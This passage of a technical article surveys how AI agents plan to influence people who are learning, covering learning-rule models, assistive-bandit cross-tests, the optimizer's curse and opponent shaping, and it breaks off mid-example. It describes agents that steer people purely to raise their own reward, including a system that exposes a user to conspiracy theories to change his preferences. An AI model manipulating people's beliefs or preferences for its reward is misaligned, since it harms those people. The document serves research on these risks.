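# When an agent plans to influence people on a wrong model of how they learn

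## How an agent plans to influence a person who is learning

Influence planning means choosing actions partly for how they will change what somebody else does later. A tutoring program does this when it rewards a pupil for trying a new method today so that she will use it unprompted next month. An autonomous car does it when it edges towards a lane because the driver there will probably brake. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a robot's policy as influential if it earns more expected reward than the robot's initial policy and the person behaves differently in response, whether or not the person benefits.

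To plan how to influence a person, an agent has to predict what the person will do. Many of the people these systems meet are still learning, whether about how a robot handles, a school subject or their own tastes, so the agent also has to predict how they will change. It does this with an assumed rule for how the person learns. Nobody has written down the true rule, and any mismatch between the two is a misspecification.

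### The learner

A learner is a person, or a simulated person, whose beliefs, preferences or habits change with experience. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe such a person by an internal state, a list of numbers θ, and two functions. The learning rule f takes the present state and a new experience e and returns the next state:

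θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), e(t))

In their general form, the whole history of experience can matter. The shorter form above assumes that θ already includes everything the learner remembers. The choice rule then turns the state into behaviour. In their version the person is "noisily optimal", meaning that in situation x she takes action u with a probability proportional to exp(Q(x, u; θ)), where Q is the long-run reward she would expect from that action if θ were correct. Actions that look better to her are more likely, but even poor ones are possible.

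One test case is a robot arm with a faulty motor, which makes the arm lag in one direction. In this case, θ is the operator's estimate of the lag. When she points at a target and the arm falls short, the learning rule raises her estimate, and under the choice rule she points a little further next time. In other test cases, θ is the person's goal, or how much she cares about one feature of a movement relative to another.

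### Putting the learner into the planning problem

An agent that plans several steps ahead usually solves a Markov decision process, which describes a decision problem by its possible states, the available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The solution is a policy that assigns an action to each state to maximize the expected sum of rewards.

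To let an agent plan its influence on a learner, the designer includes the learner's internal state in the state of the decision process. In Tian and colleagues' formulation, the state is the pair (x, θ), where x is the physical situation and θ is the learner's internal state. At each step the agent acts, the choice rule gives the probability of each action the person might take, the world moves to a new x, and the assumed learning rule updates θ. The agent then receives its reward, which may depend directly on θ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, whose transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) covers both the world and the person's cognitive state.

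When θ is part of the state, an agent can end up influencing a person just by maximising reward, even if nobody asked it to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it changes him, and he scores every later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him every time. A correct learning rule would not remove this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether Bob's original or changed preferences should count.

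Much of robotics has instead treated the person as fixed. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a series of such models. Treating people as moving obstacles produced cars that never managed to merge or got stuck at four-way stops. A later model assumed the person would follow the jointly best plan, as if the robot controlled her actions too. Others assumed she would respond greedily to the present moment, or choose the best response to the robot's plan given her own goals. That last model let a car merge in front of a driver who could be expected to slow down. The modelled responses grew more realistic, but the person in these models still responds to the same action in the same way on the hundredth day as on the first. According to the review of prior work in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*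 (2026), designers still commonly plan this way, modelling the person's reward and then optimising the robot's actions to steer her in the near future.

Tian and colleagues used simulated people to compare robots that planned with and without a model of how people learn. The person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only the robot could detect that just one tray had room. Each movement was the average of the person's command and the robot's. The robot with the learning model, which the researchers had fitted to demonstrations, pushed hard at the start, changed the person's goal, and then had little left to correct. The robot without it pushed too weakly to change anything. After repeated penalties for disagreeing with the person, it ended up carrying out their commands as given.

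The agent cannot observe θ, only what the person does. It therefore keeps a probability distribution over θ, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The new weight on each θ is proportional to the old weight times the probability of the observed action under that θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models assistance as a partially observed decision process, in which the person's internal state and the true value of each option are hidden and her choices are the evidence. A wrong learning rule therefore distorts both the agent's estimate of the person's current θ and its prediction of how the next experience will change it.

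### Simple learning rules

Researchers mostly study learning rules on the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner picks one of several options each round and sees the reward it gives. She doesn't know the options' average rewards in advance. Regret measures how badly she does by adding up, over all rounds, the difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the option she picked.

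The error-correction rule keeps one estimate q for each option and, after a payoff r, replaces it:

q becomes q + a(r − q)

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that the learner absorbs. The same rule can appear in other notation. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) plan lane merges for an autonomous car that meets the same driver repeatedly. They use a moving average to track how strongly the driver expects the car to yield: b becomes (1 − 0.25)b + 0.25y, where y is what the latest manoeuvre suggests. This rearranges to b + 0.25(y − b), which is error correction at a rate of 0.25.

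A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over the possible payoff rates. After each payoff, she multiplies the probability of each rate by the probability of that payoff under that rate. Suppose an option pays either 1 or 0 and she begins by thinking every rate equally likely. After s successes in n tries, the mean of her distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This amounts to error correction with a shrinking learning rate: her estimate moves a third of the way toward the first payoff, a quarter of the way toward the second, and a fifth of the way toward the third.

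The remaining rules are complete strategies, which settle both how the learner learns and how she chooses. An epsilon-greedy learner picks the option with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε, and a random one with probability ε; Chan and colleagues set ε at 0.1. Win-stay-lose-shift needs almost no memory. Writing h(t) for the learner's choice and a(t−1) for the option played in the round before:

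h(t) = a(t−1) if the last payoff was 1; otherwise a random other option

A Bayesian learner who uses Thompson sampling draws one plausible payoff rate for each option from her current distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. Her probability of choosing an option therefore equals the probability she assigns to its being the best.

An upper-credible-limit learner is optimistic about options she has not explored. *Correlated Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2015) lists her three steps: she computes her distribution for each option's payoff rate, finds an upper limit that the rate probably does not exceed, and picks the option with the highest limit. In *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013) set the limit at probability 1 − 1/(Kt) in round t, where K is a constant. This probability rises with t, so an option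 she has neglected slowly becomes more attractive. They found that a noisy version of this strategy, with a few adjustable parameters, reproduced the performance of people in their experiment.

The Gittins index scores each option by the best average payoff, with later rounds discounted, that the learner could expect from playing only that option and stopping whenever she liked. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal when the game never ends and later payoffs count for less. The index is hard to compute, so it is a demanding model of how a person chooses.

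### A tutor with the wrong learning rate

Suppose a tutoring program wants a pupil to value a new method. Her estimate of the method starts at 0, she learns by error correction, and the program can arrange for each attempt to pay 1. After n rewards her estimate is

q = 1 − (1 − a)^n

Suppose a tutor wants to raise a pupil's estimate from 0 to 0.9 by giving rewards of 1. If the pupil's learning rate is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94, so four rewards are enough. If the rate is 0.1, it takes 22. A tutor that assumes a rate of 0.5 when the pupil's rate is 0.1 stops after four rewards, leaving the estimate at 0.34.

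The gap is wider in her choices. Suppose she values her old method at 0.5 and chooses each method with probability proportional to exp(10q), where q is the value she gives it. The tutor forecasts that she will choose the new method 99% of the time, but she values it at 0.34 and so chooses it 17% of the time.

Suppose the tutor loses 0.05 for each reward it gives and gains 1 for success, defined as an estimate of at least 0.9 when the rewards stop. For the fast learner, the best plan is to give four rewards, for a net gain of 0.8. The slow learner would need 22 rewards, and the resulting loss of 1.1 exceeds the gain from success, so the best plan is to give none. A tutor that mistakes the slow learner for the fast one gives four rewards and loses 0.2 without succeeding. The opposite error leaves the tutor further from the best result here, because a tutor that mistakes the fast learner for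 the slow one gives no rewards and misses the net gain of 0.8.

The learning rate also determines how long the effect lasts. If the pupil's next attempt after the rewards end earns a reward of 0, the fast learner's estimate of the new method drops from 0.94 to 0.47, which is below her estimate of the old one. The slow learner's estimate would drop only from 0.90 to 0.81 if she had received all 22 rewards.

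### How the assumed rule can be wrong

The tutor had the right rule with the wrong number in it. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for the same kind of error in driving. Its planner uses a table of switching probabilities to predict whether a person will switch between leading and following. The notation distinguishes the planner's table from the person's own because the two may differ.

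A learning rule can also have the wrong form, and a good early fit may hide this. The Bayesian pupil described above starts at 0.5, and her first reward raises the estimate to 0.67, exactly as error correction at a rate of one third would. A tutor that adopts error correction at that rate predicts 0.90 after four rewards in total, but the pupil is then at 0.83 and needs eight to reach 0.90. A win-stay-lose-shift pupil has no estimate to forecast. Four rewards affect her no more than one does, and a single failure makes her switch. Mun and colleagues simulated drivers who turned cautious when unsure of the car and abruptly aggressive once it had been predictable for several steps, while the planner assumed that behaviour varied smoothly with expectations. However, the drivers updated their expectations with the same moving average as the planner, so the study tested a wrong choice rule but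 not a wrong learning rule.

Some planners don't model learning at all. Chan and colleagues represent this with an "epsilon-optimal" person, who already knows what every option is worth and errs only through occasional random slips. In their example, someone rearranges a desk to find out what suits her. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes mistakes each experiment for a settled preference. It also has no reason to show her a layout she has never tried, since it assumes she has nothing to discover.

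When there are many learners, a single rule may describe none of them. Suppose half the pupils in a class learn at a rate of 0.5 and half at 0.1. A tutor that plans for the average rate, 0.3, gives seven rewards and predicts that the pupils' estimates will reach 0.92. The fast half reach 0.99 and the slow half 0.52, for a class average of 0.76. Tian and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their user study, where they planned with one "average" model trained on data from 12 participants. Reverdy and colleagues, reviewing earlier bandit experiments, report that individuals differ in how far they use optimal strategies or simple heuristics. If so, averaging the learning rate would not be enough even with perfect data on everyone.

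The hardest mismatch to plan for may arise when the learner reacts to being influenced. Sagheb and colleagues simulate a driver who gives way at first, turns assertive once the car has merged in front of him in more than three of the last six encounters, and backs down again after a crash. The agent's attempts at influence therefore affect how this driver changes. Human participants in Sagheb and colleagues' studies also seemed to become harder to influence. An autonomous car tried to slow them on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, over 36 encounters for each participant. The 45 online participants passed the car more often at the end than at the start, and the 10 who drove a simulator in person made more progress along the road by the end. Those 10 had first practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill is an unlikely explanation. But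 the car's planner assumed a driver who never changes, so the studies cannot separate the effect of ignoring learning from the effect of ignoring resistance. As a remedy, Sagheb and colleagues propose including in the state both the driver's current strategy and the rule by which the driver responds, which also changes over time. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the person reacts to the situation without considering what the robot might do, which rules out resistance.

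These errors have three main consequences. The first is backfiring help, which leaves the learner worse off than no help would. Chan and colleagues measured this in simulated learners, and the tutor's four wasted rounds would be an example if they replaced practice that the pupil needed. The second is that an agent overrates its influence when its planning model predicts more change than the learner shows, as with the forecast of 99% against the actual 17%. The third is that a policy can be brittle, meaning that it suits one kind of learner and fails with another. The four-reward plan is the best one for a pupil who learns at 0.5, so a designer who tests it only on such pupils will find nothing wrong with it.

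## Checking what happens when the assumed learning rule is wrong

A cross-test can expose a brittle policy such as the four-reward plan. The designer builds a policy for one learning rule and runs it on learners who follow other rules:

1. List the learning rules that the person might plausibly follow.
2. For each rule, find the policy that does best with a simulated learner who follows it.
3. Run every policy on every simulated learner.
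4. Subtract what each learner earns with no help.

The results fill a table with one row for each true rule and one column for each assumed rule. The two rules match on the diagonal. The other entries show how well the agent's help works when it assumes the wrong rule, and a negative entry means the help backfired. The tutor's table is two by two, and its only negative entry is the loss from using the four-reward plan with the slow learner.

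Dialogue researchers have run tests like this for two decades, and researchers who work on tutoring programs compile a similar table, the robust evaluation matrix. According to *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Schatzmann and colleagues proposed "cross-model evaluation" in 2005 to compare simulated users. The reasoning was that if a policy trained with one simulator also does well with others, the first simulator was probably realistic, and the policy is more likely to work with real people.

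### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues ran a cross-test on learners, using a task they call the assistive multi-armed bandit. It places a robot between the learner and the options. In each round:

- The person suggests an option, h(t), based on the options taken so far and what they paid.
- The robot takes an option, a(t), which may differ from her suggestion. It decides from the record of her suggestions and its own past choices.
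- The person sees which option the robot took and what it paid. The robot never sees the payoff.

The person therefore has the information, but the robot has control. A robot that always copies her, so that a(t) = h(t), gives her exactly the result she would have had alone. This holds for every learner, and the robot needs no model of how she learns. Every negative entry in the cross-test is therefore a loss that copying would have avoided.

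Each game in the experiments had four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave 1 point with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the simulator drew that probability uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of the game. The best of the four options gives 0.8 points per round on average, so a player who knew which option that was from the start would expect about 40 points. The strongest learner without help, which follows the Gittins index, fell 3.2 points short of that ideal.

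The simulated people followed the five strategies described earlier: epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, the upper credible limit and the Gittins index. The sixth, the baseline, was the epsilon-optimal person, who was already informed and here chose at random in a tenth of the rounds. For each of the six, Chan and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. Its inputs were the robot's last choice and the person's current suggestion, and its output was a probability for each option. Training took 100 updates, each on 5,000 simulated games. Training could use the payoffs, because the simulator generated them, but the network never received them as input.

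The next experiment paired each of the six robots with each of the six people. The entries below are changes in total reward relative to the same person without help. Columns give the rule the robot assumed, and bold marks the cells where that assumption was right.

| True rule | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Already informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
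| Epsilon-greedy | **2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | **3.75** | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | **2.43** | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Already informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | **1.46** |

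The epsilon-greedy learner gains 2.13 points when the robot assumes the right learning rule and loses points when it assumes any of the others. She loses slightly if the robot assumes the Gittins index and 2.18 points if it assumes Thompson sampling. If the robot assumes she already knows what she wants, she loses 3.95 points, about a tenth of the points available.

The win-stay-lose-shift learner has the largest gain in the table, 3.75. Three of the wrong assumptions about her learning rule still help her a little, but assuming the Gittins index leaves her 2.21 worse off, and assuming she is already informed leaves her 1.97 worse off.

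When the person is a Thompson sampler, most wrong assumptions about her learning rule make little difference. A robot that assumes the right rule gains her 0.60, and robots that assume epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift or upper-credible-limit do about as well. Only the robot that assumes the Gittins rule seriously harms her.

Almost every robot helps the upper-credible-limit learner, even the one that ignores learning. Chan and colleagues added random noise to her choices, so a robot may remove much of her loss just by smoothing out that noise. The exception is the robot that assumes she uses win-stay-lose-shift. That robot increases her loss by 1.19.

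No robot helps the Gittins learner, not even the one trained for her. The informed person gains from every robot except the one trained for the Gittins learner, which leaves her 3.09 worse off. Without help, she makes about five random choices per game and loses an average of 0.3 on each, or 1.5 in total. The robot trained for the informed person recovers 1.46 of that.

Chan and colleagues conclude that modelling learning, even with the wrong rule, generally beats assuming that the person is already informed. In the table, this holds in 16 of the 20 cases where the assumed rule differs from the learner's. But in 11 of those 20 the learner still ended up worse off than with no help, so a designer cannot assume that having some model of learning is better than having none.

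Small differences in the table should be read with caution. If training had found the best policy for each learner, the robot trained with that learner would do at least as well as any other robot in that learner's row, but in three rows another robot beats it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis that includes these experiments, attributes the Gittins robot's loss with its own learner to the training method. The Gittins learner leaves almost no room for improvement, and the network updates were noisy. Repeating the training would show how much the results depend on luck. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes such a check, with five policies trained per simulator from different random starting points.

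### How help leaves the learner worse off

In an example from Hadfield-Menell, a person wants one drink each morning, either tea or coffee. The one she likes is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. Making a drink herself subtracts 0.1, but a robot can make one for her before she wakes.

If she knows which drink she likes, the robot should wait one day, see what she makes, and serve that from then on. If the robot follows this plan when she does not know yet, she picks at random on the first morning and gets that drink every day afterwards. Half the time it is the wrong one, so she averages 0.5 a day. Without the robot, she would learn her preference from the first cup and then get 0.9 a day. The robot does best if it makes a drink on the first day so that she can find out what she likes, lets her choose on the second, and copies that choice afterwards. She then gets 1 a day.

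Chan and colleagues analyse a robot that makes the same mistake in the bandit. It takes whichever option the person has suggested most often. With an informed person this works very well. If her suggestions are independent from round to round and she suggests the best option most often, the robot's expected regret over the whole game is at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option and f* is how often she suggests it, while μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for each inferior option i. With four options and random choices in a tenth of the rounds, f* is 0.925 and each fᵢ is 0.025. The bound is then about 1.55 times the sum of the payoff gaps, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, even the best strategy's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

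The same robot can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues sketch a proof for a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the best average reward so far. She has two options and already knows the reward from one of them.

Suppose the familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the unfamiliar one gives 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 in the rest. She tries the unfamiliar option first, and in 30% of games it gives 0. Her average for it is now 0, so she suggests the familiar one. The robot has counted one suggestion for each, and if it breaks ties in favour of the latest, it takes the familiar option. That gives the 0.5 she expected, so she suggests it again, and each repeat widens the familiar option's lead in the robot's count. They never try the better option again, and they lose 0.2 per round on average. Since this happens in at least 30% of games,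 the long-run average loss across all games is at least 0.06 per round. Bandit theorists call such a team inconsistent, meaning that its average regret per round does not shrink to zero.

A purely greedy learner would get stuck even without the robot, so the harm the robot adds is easier to see with an epsilon-greedy learner. In this game she suggests the option she has abandoned about once in 20 rounds, by chance. Alone, she would try it each time, and the payoffs would eventually correct her estimate. The robot treats these suggestions as mistakes. Once she has suggested the familiar option a few more times than the other, the robot almost never carries out a suggestion of the abandoned one, which removes her only exploration. This probably explains much of the 3.95 loss in the table, although the trained network may not behave exactly like a robot that counts suggestions.

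Chan and colleagues also prove that a simple change fixes the problem in the long run. The robot sets aside some rounds to try each option, and these rounds become rarer over time but never stop. In all other rounds, it takes the option she has suggested most often. Because she keeps seeing payoffs from every option, her averages approach the true rates, and the best option becomes her most frequent suggestion. This works with any person who suggests the option with the best average more often than any other, even if her choices are noisy. The proof doesn't guarantee how quickly this happens, and Hadfield-Menell notes that such a team may take arbitrarily long to settle.

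The trained robots developed a similar pattern in a variant of the game where the robot moves first. In each round it either takes an option itself or lets the person choose, so it can observe her only by giving up control. A robot trained for a learner first explored by taking options evenly, so that she could see their rewards. It then observed her choices and finally took the option she seemed to favour. A robot trained for an informed person skipped the exploration. In this variant and in one where the person and the robot took turns, help that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in almost every case.

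### What five choices tell the robot

Assuming the wrong learning rule can mislead a robot even if the robot only watches. Chan and colleagues tested this by having simulated people make five choices and using Bayes' rule to compute a probability distribution over the four payoff rates. They did this once with the person's true learning rule and once assuming she was already informed. The score is the logarithm of the distribution's density at the true rates. Before any observation the distribution is uniform and the score is 0, so a negative score means watching her made the estimate worse.

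| True rule | Robot assumes the true rule | Robot assumes she is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Already informed | 1.55 | 1.55 |

For three of the five learners, the robot that ignored learning would have done better to keep its original uniform distribution. As in the desk example, it mistakes trials for preferences, so it counts even an option that the person tried once and rejected as evidence that she likes it.

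Knowing the correct learning rule does not always help much either. With the Thompson sampler and the upper-credible-limit learner, the robot can infer almost nothing from five choices, even if it knows exactly how they learn.

### Why a poor learner can be easier to help

The win-stay-lose-shift learner does badly alone because she abandons even an excellent option after a single failure. With the right robot, her regret is 3.5, close to the Gittins learner's 3.2. The robot lowers her regret by 3.75, so without it her regret would be about 7.3, more than twice the Gittins learner's.

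She is easy to help because her suggestions reveal every payoff. If the robot takes option 3 and she suggests option 3 again, it must have paid 1. If the robot then takes option 1 and she suggests option 4, option 1 must have paid 0. The robot can therefore use any strategy it could use if it saw the payoffs itself, including the best possible one. Chan and colleagues prove that the best robot for this learner matches the lowest regret achievable in the ordinary bandit. To do so, it must use her suggestions to infer what the last option paid instead of treating them as requests for the next round.

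They also prove a limit for learners in general, using mutual information, which measures in bits how much her suggestions reveal about which option is best. If the robot's chance of taking an inferior option in some round is at most f, and there are N options, then her suggestions up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits

With four options, no robot can keep its chance of error to 10% if the person's choices reveal less than 0.8 bits of information. In simulations with 12 variants of the learners, those whose first five choices carried more information had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who chose more randomly were harder to help.

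This kind of help depends heavily on the robot reading her suggestions correctly. A learner who shifts after a win and stays after a loss reveals just as much as one who follows win-stay-lose-shift. But a robot that expects win-stay-lose-shift would read each of her failures as a success and steer towards the worst option. Hadfield-Menell points out that such a mismatch can lead the pair to minimise her reward. The danger is smaller when her own choices take effect, as in the variant where the robot moves first. Staying with a failing option then lowers her reward, so she has a reason to prefer win-stay-lose-shift and the robot has a reason to expect it.

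Hadfield-Menell also ran a cross-test on a cooking game in which the person knows the recipe she wants and the robot has to work it out. Her actions both help make the dish and give the robot evidence about the recipe. When she chose ingredients partly to inform the robot, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over robots trained on different models of her, even when her choices were noisy. When she chose without regard to what the robot could infer, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if her choices were also noisy.

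### Why assuming epsilon-greedy transfers and assuming the Gittins index does not

In the bandit cross-test, only the robot trained for an epsilon-greedy learner helps all four learners who have room to improve. Chan and colleagues call this result intriguing and leave the explanation to future work.

A likely reason is that the epsilon-greedy learner explores too little and sometimes chooses at random, so a robot that helps her has to try options for her and wait for a suggestion to recur before trusting it. Both habits suit any learner who tends to suggest whatever has given the best rewards so far, much as the robot with reserved rounds works for a whole family of noisy learners. But a learner who doesn't need these habits does worse. The Gittins learner, who already explores well, loses 1.09.

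The Gittins learner explores efficiently and never chooses at random, so a robot trained for her has little reason to explore and can treat each suggestion as precise evidence. Both habits backfire with a noisier person. For example, when the informed person chooses at random, the robot may take it as a sign that the previous option has stopped giving rewards. Poor training may also account for part of the damage, since this robot lost 0.71 even with the Gittins learner. Training for the Gittins learner helped the upper-credible-limit learner by 0.74, although Chan and colleagues write that it hurts performance "across the board".

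If the same pattern holds elsewhere, it is safer to assume a noisy learner who explores too little than a skilled one. A designer who does not know the true rule still has to choose a column, by either its average or its worst entry.

### Tests with people and with richer tasks

Chan and colleagues name two main limits of their experiments. All their learners were simple simulated strategies, and the task had no changing state, so the robot's choice in one round never affected the rewards from the options in later rounds.

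People do seem to differ in ways that affect how well agents can help them. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played a six-option bandit for 30 rounds with agents that could only make suggestions. The best agent explored at first and grew greedier as the end approached. Its average regret when playing alone was 22, compared with 23 for both a standard algorithm that kept exploring and people without help. Yet people paired with it did better than people paired with the standard algorithm by an average of 6 points. An epsilon-greedy agent with a regret of 36 when playing alone helped people about as well as the standard algorithm did.

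People changed their choice to match a suggestion only about 4% of the time, roughly once per game, but the suggestions affected their later choices. The participants fell into two groups. Most of those who explored early and then turned greedy scored best with the agent that did the same. Among those who explored at a steady rate, nearly 40% scored best with the epsilon-greedy agent. Pandya and colleagues formed these groups after seeing the data, so the match between person and agent is only suggestive. The agents had no model of the person, so the study could not test a wrong learning rule.

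The user study by Tian and colleagues involved planning with a learning rule in a task with changing states, but it used a single average model, so it covers only one column of a cross-test.

Studies of people who already know what they want have used more complex tasks. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft, where only the person knows the plan and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. With a simulated person, the assistant cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%. It also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The most useful simulated people combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. But all of these people belong in the "already informed" row of the bandit table.

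Dialogue systems can be used to check directly whether a cross-test predicts results with people. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for finding or booking a restaurant, some based on hand-written rules and others trained on recorded conversations. They trained one dialogue system with each simulated user, ran every system with all six, and then had 100 people try each system.

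| Simulated user in training | Success with that user | Average success with all six | Share solved with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, template sentences | 0.975 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| Hand-written rules, retrieved sentences | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Hand-written rules, generated sentences | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
| Learned behaviour, template sentences | 0.990 | 0.616 | 0.781 |
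| Learned behaviour, retrieved sentences | 0.935 | 0.573 | 0.823 |
| Learned behaviour, learned end to end | 0.770 | 0.461 | 0.607 |

The system with the best score on its own simulated user came fifth with people. The average over all six simulated users ranked the best and worst systems correctly and put the others in nearly the right order, but it predicted the actual success rates poorly. Two of the systems trained on learned behaviour scored about 0.6 in the cross-test and about 0.8 with people. Shi and colleagues attribute these systems' weakness to gaps in training. Their simulated users rarely asked whether anything else was available, so the systems had little practice with a question that real people ask.

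More recently, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with language models in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a language model instructed to play a user beat the original assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The one trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time. Testing the assistants with simulated users they hadn't trained with gave a similar result without human participants. The first assistant did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the second also did well with the role-playing ones. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest this kind of test as a practical substitute for a study with people.

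Cross-testing can fail if all the simulated users are wrong in the same way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators made the agents' task easier and inflated their success rates. If every learner in a cross-test is more predictable or more patient than real people, a policy can do well with all of them and still fail with real people.

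## Spotting an agent that overrates its influence

When a cross-test misses a fault in the agent's model, the agent will probably choose a plan that depends on that fault, because planning tends to select the options that the model overrates.

### Why planning makes a model's errors worse

A planner predicts what each plan will achieve and carries out the one with the highest prediction. Every prediction contains some error, so when several plans are about equally good, the planner usually picks the one it overestimates most. If ten plans are equally good and their prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the highest prediction exceeds that plan's true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The excess is about 0.85 standard deviations with three plans and about 2 with thirty. The number of plans grows quickly as the agent plans further ahead.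 With four possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 five-step plans. The excess grows more slowly than it would with independent errors, because plans that share steps also share errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. The 2007 correction to that paper gives figures that imply a choice among three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.21 standard deviations and the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time.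 *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for anyone who optimises against data. The bias follows from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the averages.

An agent can overrate its influence whenever it weighs steering a person against leaving her alone. Suppose a safe plan is worth 5 whatever she does, and a steering plan is worth 10 if she adapts and 0 if she doesn't. The agent assumes a learning rule that gives her a 0.8 probability of adapting, so it values the steering plan at 8 and chooses it. The true probability is 0.3, so the agent gets 3 on average, instead of the 8 it expected or the 5 the safe plan would have given.

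The agent can get less than it expects even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose the true probability is still 0.3, but the agent's estimate is 0 half the time and 0.6 the other half. When the estimate is 0, the agent plays safe and gets the 5 it expected. When the estimate is 0.6, the agent expects 6 from steering and gets 3, so every steering plan it carries out falls short of its expectations.

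The opposite mistake, underrating influence, doesn't show up as a failed prediction. An agent that assumes a probability of 0.3 for a person whose true probability is 0.8 takes the safe plan, expects 5 points and gets 5. Steering would have earned it 3 more points.

A wrong learning rule does more damage than random error because it biases the estimates for every plan that relies on it in the same direction. If the assumed learning rate is too high, the planner overrates every steering plan but not the safe one, so it shifts towards steering in general.

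Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose past steering plans were worth 4 on average, with a variance of 4, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a variance of 16. An estimate of 8 then gets a weight of 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2, and the adjusted value is 4 + 0.2 × (8 − 4) = 4.8, which makes the safe plan the better choice. The average of 4 has to come from real outcomes, since an average of the agent's own predictions would contain the same fault. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that estimating the chosen option's value and minimising regret call for different corrections.

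### Two agents that each expect the other to give way

In opponent shaping, one learning algorithm plans how to influence another. Researchers can write down both the learning rule that the first algorithm assumes the second uses and the rule the second actually uses, so they can trace exactly what a mismatch does.

Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which treats everyone else as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) writes the naive learner's rule as

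φ(t+1) = φ(t) + α∇R

where φ stands for the learner's parameters, α is its learning rate, and ∇R is the direction in which its own reward rises fastest. A LOLA agent chooses its parameters θ¹ to maximise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), the return it would get after the other agent takes the predicted step Δθ². That step depends on θ¹, so the agent can gain by changing what the other agent learns.

The method works well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. With the payoffs LOLA's designers used, each player gets −1 per round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports a replication in which LOLA agents got −1.04 and naive learners got −1.98, close to the original −1.06 and −1.98.

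In other games, two LOLA agents can do worse than two naive learners. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, illustrate this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. One pedals with force x and the other with force y, and each wants to minimise a loss:

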